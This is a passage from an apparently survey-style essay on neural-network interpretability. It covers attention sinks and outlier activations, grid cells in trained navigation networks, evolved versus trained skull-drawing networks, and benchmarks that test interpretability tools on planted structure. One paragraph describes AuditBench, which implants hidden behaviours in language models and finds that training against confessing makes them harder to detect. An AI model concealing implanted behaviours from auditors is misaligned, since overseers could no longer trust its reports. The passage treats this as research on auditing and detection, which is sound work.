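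Replacing softmax can cause new problems as models grow. Softpick, an alternative that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, removes sinks in small models, but its advantage shrinks with size. Sood, Singh and Bansal (*Underscoring the Problem*, 2026) tested whether models could repeat a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of text. A Softpick model with 130 million parameters succeeded 99.8% of the time, but one with 230 million never did. A variant that differed only in how it calculated gradients succeeded every time at the larger size. Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

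### Why the outliers sit in single channels

None of this explains why the huge values sit in single channels. A transformer can compute the same function with its residual stream rotated, so one would expect a large feature to be spread over many channels.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for what breaks the symmetry in a model with 200 million parameters. Outliers remained when they replaced the normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned just as well, and its residual stream had no outlier channels. But the outliers reappeared when the researchers rotated the activations back to the axes that the layers use for their weights. This pointed to the optimiser, Adam, which treats each weight separately:

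$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose two weights have a steady gradient of $(3, 4)$. Adam divides each entry by its typical size, so it moves both weights equally, along $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient has coordinates $(5, 0)$, Adam moves straight along the gradient, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale each weight, would follow the gradient in both cases.

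In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. The kurtosis of the residual stream exceeded 100 with Adam but stayed near zero, as in a bell curve, with SGD. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues designed an optimiser, OrthoAdam, to keep Adam's speed without the outliers. It applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, calculates Adam's averages from the rotated gradients and rotates the resulting step back. In a model that also had softmax-1 and a single learned scale in each normalisation layer, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 140 to 3, the value for a bell curve. But kurtosis rose to 323 when they restored ordinary softmax, and to 381 when they restored a separate scale for each channel. Changing Adam is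 therefore not always enough to prevent outliers, because other parts of the design can also produce them.

The optimiser also affects outliers in larger models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers by using a different optimiser from Adam. Developers are also starting to use other optimisers at larger scale. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 was pretrained with a version of Muon, which rescales the update to a weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling each weight's update separately.

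### How weight decay limits their growth

McClendon and colleagues studied how massive activations change during training, in released Pythia models and in small models of their own. Three seeds of Pythia-410M had no overlap among the three channels with the largest activations. Massive activations therefore recur across seeds, but chance seems to determine which channels carry them. In the standard run, the three channels that ended up with the largest activations already had the largest after about 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

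The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. McClendon and colleagues took a model near its peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation on the sink token fell by 11% with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, and kept rising without it.

They explain the peak as a balance. If training pushes a massive activation of size $m$ upwards with a force $c/m$, and weight decay of strength $\lambda$ pulls it down with a force $\lambda m$, growth stops when

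$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}.$$

Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak, and the measured peaks followed this rule closely. The researchers chose the form $c/m$ to match those measurements, so this is not an independent test. But Sun and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a much larger model, whose largest activation more than tripled without weight decay.

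Adam also matters to the growth of the large channels. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient pushed on the weights that write to these channels only about a hundredth as hard as weight decay pulled them back. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which greatly amplifies small but persistent gradients, and after this step the push exceeded the pull. This balance between the gradient and weight decay describes only how the channels rise and peak. McClendon and colleagues don't know why some large channels later collapse while others survive.

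### Do they do useful work?

Sun and colleagues describe the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks as a by-product of the standard design. Other researchers argue that each does something the model needs.

Barbero and colleagues describe two uses for sinks. The first is to let a head do nothing. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is very small. The second is to prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, so after many layers or over a long text, the tokens' representations can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink adds little to this blending. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further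 through Gemma 7B's representations without the start marker.

Their theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with strong sinks rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In models with 120 million parameters, sinks hardly formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common when the texts were longer.

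Sun and colleagues' results on context length fit this theory less well. Their models had a sink ratio of 42% with a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% with 4,096. Sinks became rare when every prediction that counted came after a long stretch of text, which is where over-mixing should be worst. These results suggest that over-mixing isn't the only reason for sinks, but they don't rule it out as one reason, because the two groups used models of very different sizes and Sun and colleagues also changed which predictions counted.

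Massive activations may help stabilise training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that when many tokens attend to a sink, their gradients flow back to it. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as at other early tokens. RMSNorm divides a token's activations by their overall size, and in the backward pass it shrinks the gradient by about the same factor, so a massive activation protects earlier layers from a large gradient. When Chen and colleagues weakened these gradients in another way, massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

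*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers also let a model adjust the strength of its other channels through normalisation, and that removing them without a substitute harms performance. Adding a learned scale before normalisation in a 24.6-billion-parameter model reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988.

These findings are compatible if heads in many models need a way to contribute almost nothing when they have nothing to add, but the mechanism depends on the model's design. Softmax-1, input-dependent gates and sinks could all meet this need, which would make it a case of weak universality. The evidence is still indirect, because sinks could disappear from gated models for some other reason. A direct test would compare how often heads add almost nothing, and on which inputs, in models with sinks, gates and softmax-1. Similar patterns would be strong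 evidence for a common need.

### What a survey of models would have missed

Comparing more conventional models, or more random seeds, could not have shown whether massive activations come from language itself or from how developers build models. Nearly all large language models have used softmax attention, normalised the input to each block and been trained with Adam or a similar optimiser.

*μnit Scaling* (2025) shows that agreement across model sizes can be misleading. It compared standard models with models designed to keep their internal values near a fixed scale, at 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At all four sizes, the standard models had outliers in the inputs to their blocks and the redesigned models did not. Any choice that models share can create the same problem, including the training target, which affects whether navigation networks develop grid cells.

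Once researchers understood the mechanism, they knew which of the many shared design choices to change. They changed the normalisation because spikes affect attention through it. They also changed the softmax or added a gate, because softmax weights add up to 1 and a head's attention therefore has to go somewhere.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that outliers form because the residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and final answer. He gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate channel for each job, but the outliers formed again in the answer channel, so this guess about the mechanism was wrong. Vemula concludes that massive activations are robust to changes in architecture, but the successful interventions show that this isn't true of every change.

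The distinction already affects interpretability tools. In ordinary transformers, researchers can find massive activations by looking for the largest values in each layer, and these usually lead them to the sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found this method less reliable in models that replace some of their attention layers with a kind that needs less compute. The sink tokens in these models had lower and less stable activations, so the researchers had to use attention itself to locate them.

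## Grid cells and image networks that solve the same task differently

Attention sinks depend on how developers build and train transformers, which isn't surprising because predicting text doesn't obviously require them. A structure seems more likely to be universal when it looks ideal for its task. Two studies, one on navigation and one on drawing a picture, kept the task fixed and changed how networks learned it.

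### Neurons that fire on a lattice

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at the corners of a regular lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each animal has several modules with different spacings. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or a few seemingly random places.

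*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that grid cells support path integration, tracking your position by adding up your movements. If you walk three metres east and four metres north in the dark, you can use path integration to work out that you are five metres from where you started. Mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at path integration.

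In 2018, two groups trained neural networks on navigation tasks and reported grid-like neurons, although one group's lattices were often square and the other's were hard to distinguish from smoothed noise. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues then obtained clear hexagonal lattices. These papers suggested that path integration by itself produces grid cells in both brains and artificial networks, which would make them a strong example of universality.

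### More than 11,000 networks

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this claim using code from the earlier papers. Each network received a starting position and a sequence of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, and was trained to output its position. The networks varied in architecture (four recurrent designs), activation function, optimiser, loss, dropout, weight penalty and seed.

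They also varied the training target, the form in which a network had to report its position. The simplest target is a pair of coordinates, and another is the activity of a set of artificial place cells, each with a preferred location. In the Gaussian version, a cell's activity peaks at that location and falls smoothly to zero around it. A difference of Gaussians subtracts a second, wider bump, which leaves a ring of negative activity around the centre. A difference of softmaxes has a similar shape, but each set of bumps is scaled before the subtraction so that the cells' activities add up to 1.

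The researchers counted a network as successful at path integration if its average error was below 10 centimetres. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one of its hidden neurons scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry. This criterion is lenient because a neuron can score well with a triangular pattern that never repeats. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had previously produced grid cells.

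Most of the more than 11,000 networks learned the task, but few met even this criterion for grid cells. Lattices emerged when the target was the difference of softmaxes, but not when it was coordinates or Gaussian bumps. Modest changes to the width of the difference of softmaxes could make the lattices disappear.

The earlier papers had described their training target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described and found no grids. They then searched for other heights. Only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did poorly.

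Real place cells vary in size, and many fire in several places. When the researchers gave the artificial place cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids.

### Why one target produces a lattice

A network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden neurons' activities, so the patterns in those activities must combine to produce the target. Training favours the patterns that account for most of the target. When every artificial place cell has the same shape, these patterns are waves across the arena, and that shape determines which wavelength is strongest.

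Suppose the centre of each bump has width $\sigma$, the surround is twice as wide, and the two have equal volume, so that they cancel out overall. The strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is then proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

This is zero at $k=0$ because the centre and surround cancel when the wave is a constant level. It is close to zero at high frequencies because smooth bumps contain no fine ripples. The peak lies in between, at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma$. For a width $\sigma$ of 12 centimetres, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres, and doubling the width doubles the wavelength.

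Waves in all directions are equally strong, so the formula doesn't explain why the lattice is hexagonal. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the hexagons arise because the hidden neurons' activity can't be negative. This favours adding three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees, and their crests meet on a hexagonal lattice.

A plain Gaussian has no surround, so its strongest component is the constant level, which has no pattern. Two Gaussians of equal height also fail, because a surround twice as wide as the centre has four times its volume in two dimensions, so the constant level still dominates. The softmaxes avoid this by balancing the centre and surround.

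The width of the target, which the programmer chose, therefore determines the spacing of the lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing increased steadily with this width. Almost every network developed only one spacing, whereas the brain has several. The theory is better at predicting when grids will not form than when they will. When the targets were differences of Gaussians, no lattices appeared outside the range of heights the theory allows, but most networks inside that range had none either.

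### The dispute and the current theory

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered it twice. The two groups disagreed partly about how finely the settings have to be tuned. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for fine tuning interesting but not fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the target a bigger problem, because plain Gaussians describe real place cells better than bumps with a negative surround do. The dependence on the target refutes the broad claim that path integration is enough to produce grid cells, but not Sorscher and colleagues' theory, which itself requires the surround.

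Path integration still seems to be essential for aligning the lattices of different grid cells. Objectives that only reward an efficient code for position can produce hexagonal lattices, but some are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others, which experiments have not found in animals. Adding path integration aligns them. If all the cells in a module share one lattice, the cell that is active now and the animal's next step determine which cell should become active next, wherever the animal is. If some lattices were rotated, the next cell would also depend on the animal's location.

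The number of modules depends on how the objective rewards telling positions apart. Many objectives keep rewarding a network for separating positions that it already distinguishes well, and these lead to a single module. Dorrell and colleagues instead penalise each pair of positions $x$ and $x'$ by an amount that depends on

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $g(x)$ lists the neurons' activities at $x$ and $\sigma$ now sets how different two lists must be. Once two positions have very different activities, the penalty is almost zero, so the code can improve only by separating positions that it still confuses. Combined with path integration and limits on neural activity, this produces several modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several modules in this way, and Schaeffer co-wrote the other one.

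The review concludes that networks learn grid cells robustly when their objective combines path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity, although the exact requirements remain unclear. This is compatible with the 2022 sweep, which mostly tested path integration without the newer objectives. But some of these objectives have a built-in length. One common choice rewards the network when equal steps in space produce equal changes in activity, up to a certain distance, and that distance controls the grid spacing.

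The best code also depends on the number of neurons. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code under several objectives and found that place cells were best under all of them when there were more neurons than positions to distinguish. Grids were best only when neurons were scarce and the code had to support path integration. These are ideal codes, not trained networks, but they suggest that a lattice in a small network might disappear in a wider one.

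A network with grid cells may not use them as the brain does. Two studies cited in the review found that ordinary recurrent networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. The networks seem to rely instead on neurons that respond in parallel stripes, with each group tracking movement along one direction. The brain seems to path-integrate using cells that respond both to lattice positions and to the animal's heading. Finding the same lattice in both is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

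A high similarity score is weak evidence too. An earlier study reported that networks of this kind predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the score partly measured how many dimensions a network's activity occupied, since a regression can fit the recordings more easily when the activity has more dimensions. Architectures with higher-dimensional activity did score higher, although the researchers call this correlation preliminary. Increasing a network's width inflates CKA, another similarity score, in a similar way.

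### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the grid-cell experiments, networks with different internal structures were about equally accurate. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs were almost the same for every input tested. One came from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where visitors bred pictures.

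Each Picbreeder picture comes from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose their favourites as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by mutating the parents' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could choose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

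Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

The network's only input is a position in the picture, so the researchers could show everything a neuron does as a single image, colouring each pixel by the neuron's activation there. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images are an irregular patchwork of fine detail, and symmetry appears only at the output.

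The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately, when one computation could serve both. It is entangled because parts of the picture that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, which stores each regularity once and lets independent features vary without affecting one another.

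They tested this with weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In a similar network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeping the trained networks' weights mostly distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The researchers selected the published examples but released all the sweeps.

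The trained network might have tidy features along directions that mix several neurons, so the researchers redrew each layer along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. The result looked only slightly more organised. They also changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating the layer at random and then sweeping one weight. The evolved network's skull still changed in orderly ways, while the trained network's still broke up. This is good evidence that a simple rotation wouldn't reveal hidden order in the trained network, but it doesn't rule out features in superposition, since these are not perpendicular.

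The order of discovery may explain more of the difference than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which NEAT also evolved networks, but towards a fixed Picbreeder image, and these networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. In Picbreeder, the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry.

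The comparison also favours the evolved network. The target picture was that network's own output, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, and people had chosen the network and its ancestors partly for how their pictures looked. Nothing in training by gradient descent favoured such a solution. Every pixel was in the training data, so the trained network never had to use symmetry to predict an unseen part of the picture.

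### Can gradient descent find the tidy solution?

Two follow-up studies suggest that it sometimes can, at least in part. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparsity alone can't explain the change.

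Do and colleagues also varied each network's depth, adding or removing up to three layers, and scored each version by the share of weights they could disturb without making the object unrecognisable to a vision-language model. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell in both shallower and deeper networks. If the score is right, adding layers can destroy this kind of structure. But disturbing a weight that hardly affects the picture also leaves the object recognisable, so the score partly measures robustness to damage.

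*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, changed the training objective instead. While a network learned to draw a butterfly, a small autoencoder compressed each neuron's image into two numbers and rebuilt the image from them. The new objective penalised the network for neurons whose images the autoencoder rebuilt badly. This produced more symmetric neurons, but not with every seed, and the network drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

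A transformer trained on division modulo 97 can fit its training problems long before it can solve new ones. In one experiment, an ordinary transformer with weight decay typically needed 98,000 steps to solve at least 99% of the unseen problems. With an autoencoder that compressed attention weights, it needed 8,000. Some of the benefit may come from having any tight constraint at all, because one autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the number of steps to 33,000.

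By the time the ordinary transformer could solve unseen problems, its neurons had developed highly regular patterns without an autoencoder. This matters to the original hypothesis because it shows that gradient descent can produce an orderly representation when the network has to generalise to unseen examples, which the skull network never had to do.

A third project could help separate the effect of the search from the effect of human taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. The models' pictures were less varied than people's and tended to change in smaller steps. The project focused on the pictures rather than the networks' internal structure, but researchers can use it to rerun the search and change one part at a time.

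### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training also tends to give large models fractured, entangled representations. They argue that this could hamper generalisation, creativity and further learning, especially on subjects with little training data. They leave open whether more data, other architectures or a different training method would fix the problem.

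Their evidence from large models comes mostly from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. An image generator from March 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. The researchers infer that the models had separate procedures for what should have been one skill. Each model may instead have had a single procedure that failed on less familiar inputs, and behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations.

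GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its procedures, or may only have learned enough separate ones to hide the problem. If a model can be fractured whether it succeeds or fails, its behaviour can't test the hypothesis. The researchers also cite studies of models' internals that found collections of narrow rules for arithmetic and for the board game Othello. These studies are better evidence, although a collection of rules need not be as disordered as the skull network.

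By contrast, Sheppard and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent counting, days of the week and colours in smooth, regular shapes. They also cite a drop of 18.3% in GPT-5's ability to follow instructions when prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments. Makou and colleagues' transfer test counts against this idea for copying, because rare and common words seemed to share one mechanism.

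Kumar and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment: train one network on two skull images, then four, eight and so on, and see whether it begins to use a single representation of their symmetry. Researchers could learn more by withholding half of some skulls, so that the network would have to use symmetry to complete them. They would also need to vary the network's size separately from the number of skulls, because a larger network might store more fragments, while more examples might encourage it to unify them.

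### What performance leaves out

The two skull networks would score the same on a performance test, and navigation networks would pass one with or without grid cells. Only the neurons' activity maps and the weight sweeps revealed the differences. This matters for safety because systems that give the same answers now may respond differently to further training or damage if their internal structures differ. The sweeps show this directly for small changes to the weights.

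A researcher who inspected only one navigation network, trained on the softmax target, would have found real grid cells and might have concluded that the task required them. The sweep showed that it did not, by changing the target while keeping the task the same.

The skull networks pose a different problem for interpretability. When researchers find no clear structure in a network, their tools may have missed it, or the network may have little structure to find. Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers may blame their tools because they assume a successful network must be well organised inside. The trained skull network is a reason to question that assumption.

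## Testing the tools on networks with known structure

To test whether an interpretability tool misses real structure or reports structure that isn't there, researchers need networks whose structure they already know. They can plant a structure in a network and see whether the tool recovers it, or run the tool on an untrained network, which has learned nothing. They can also count how many different explanations of one network pass the usual criteria.

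### Planting a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what each component does. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, and they have no features in superposition, so a method that works on them might fail on ordinary networks.

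Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs:

1. Assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP block.
2. Run the program and the transformer on one input, but overwrite a step and its assigned component with their values from a second input.
3. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

An earlier version of this method swapped only the assigned components, so the others could still affect the output. Suppose a program computes $3x+2$, and one of three components is meant to do the whole computation. The other two could add $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. Every swap of the assigned component would give the right answer, but swapping either of the others would change the output. The stricter method also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

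The benchmark contains 86 such transformers. One implements a simplified version of the circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the rest run compiled programs. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers. However, while replacing the activity of unassigned components with its average had no effect on the output, setting it to zero did for some components. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but they concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate.

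They then scored several search methods by how well each ranked true connections above false ones in 16 of the transformers. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand had not shown which of the two was better. Attribution patching did about as well as ACDC when it averaged the gradient over several points, and poorly when it did not. The planting may partly explain the poor result, because these transformers had unusually small gradients.

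### How much the methods miss

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how many connections each method gets wrong on the same 16 transformers, which a ranking doesn't show. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which records activations and uses regression to predict each unit's activation from those of a few earlier units. In the table, precision is the share of reported connections that are real, and recall is the share of real connections that the method reports.

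| Method | False connections per network | Missed connections per network | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradient | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The planted circuits have only 3.3 connections on average, and even the best of these methods missed about half of them. In nine of the networks, the circuit has two connections, and the best method found exactly one each time. In another network, all three methods missed every true connection and reported two false ones.

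These test networks are tiny transformers that each do one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on leading language models. That seems right, but a method that succeeds on them could still fail on a model that does thousands of tasks with shared components.

### Inducing modules and then finding them

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a looser kind of planting. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning to move an agent around a grid, either to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or to fetch the right key. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised long connections:

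$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance matters. The training procedure also moved important neurons to positions that lowered the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis.

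A standard clustering algorithm often cut these modules into pieces. Soligo and colleagues improved it by merging pieces to maximise the sum of two scores, one for how isolated the modules were and one for how well they matched groups of neurons with correlated activity. This raised isolation by 16.8% and the match by 33.7%. Those gains are weak evidence that the algorithm found the right modules, because it was designed to raise those scores.

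Interventions provide a more independent test. Setting all of one module's weights to −50 cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and a similar change cut up and down moves by 95% in another. Part of this effect is expected, because large negative weights into an action's output suppress that action whatever the rest of the module does. The agent's other moves are more informative. In the obstacle tasks, the share of actions that ended in failure didn't rise, so the remaining modules still worked.

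The penalty encourages modules but doesn't specify what they should do, so there is no known set of correct modules from which to calculate the method's miss rate. The penalty also lowered the agent's success rate, by about 12% in the obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task by the time modules emerged. The networks in which the method finds modules were trained to have them. Soligo and colleagues expect modules to be less independent in more complex networks and tasks, and suggest that changing activations instead of weights may be more informative there.

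### Does success on planted structure carry over?

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders in a similar way, by planting features instead of circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

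When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they captured about 67% of the variance in the activations. When the features ranged from appearing in about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to what happens in language models, all four designs captured 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

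Failures like these seem to occur in real models too. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. Autoencoders trained on it showed problems already seen in language models, including good reconstructions built from poor features.

There is less evidence that successes carry over. *AuditBench* (2026) tested this kind of detection by implanting hidden behaviours in 56 working language models and giving an automated investigator various tools to find them. Success varied greatly with the method of implanting. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made behaviours harder to find. A success rate measured with one method of implanting therefore doesn't carry over to another, so it is a poor guide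 to behaviour that nobody implanted. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model.

These tests also depend on the model actually showing the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, by at least 20 percentage points at the low end of the confidence interval. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, there may be little planted behaviour in that model to find.

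### Running the tools on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders would find interpretable features in networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made randomised versions by replacing the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

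They trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of what activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but in Pythia-6.9B the scores largely overlapped. The test therefore became worse at telling trained from random networks as models grew.

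As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word looked different every time. Explanations of the resulting features scored close to chance, which shows that the judge was not accepting every explanation.

The explanations of the randomised networks may well be true. Suppose a layer receives $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features of the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

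$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An autoencoder can recover them, and "active on the word *the*" may correctly describe one. But that doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. Matching neurons between models is less prone to this problem because untrained networks produce few matches.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they found a measure that separates the two cases better. If a fraction $p_t$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $t$, its entropy is

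$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but stayed low in randomised models. It was also high for the noise control, whose features mean nothing, so high entropy is evidence of an abstract feature only if the feature also has a good explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that even a feature with a plausible explanation may not reappear in an autoencoder trained with another seed.

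Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite control, keeping the trained model and randomising part of the autoencoder. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version and let them move slightly from those values in another. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these partly random autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

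The control leaves autoencoders some room to learn. Directions that could move had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, so up to 36% of their squared length could be learned. An autoencoder with fixed directions can still learn when to use them. The result therefore shows that high scores on these tests are not enough to establish that the learned directions are the ones the model uses, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders find nothing.

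One remedy is to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this on artificial data by scoring autoencoders with scrambled weights and a perfect one that uses the true features. A reliable score should rank the perfect one highest and the scrambled ones lowest.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

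They first tested each candidate circuit by removing the rest of the network, and kept the 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer. For each one, they searched for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that consistently tracked the computation. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activity could represent each step. To pass, a match had to predict the network's output perfectly when they swapped in activity from other inputs. They found 159 matches, including some for both algorithms.

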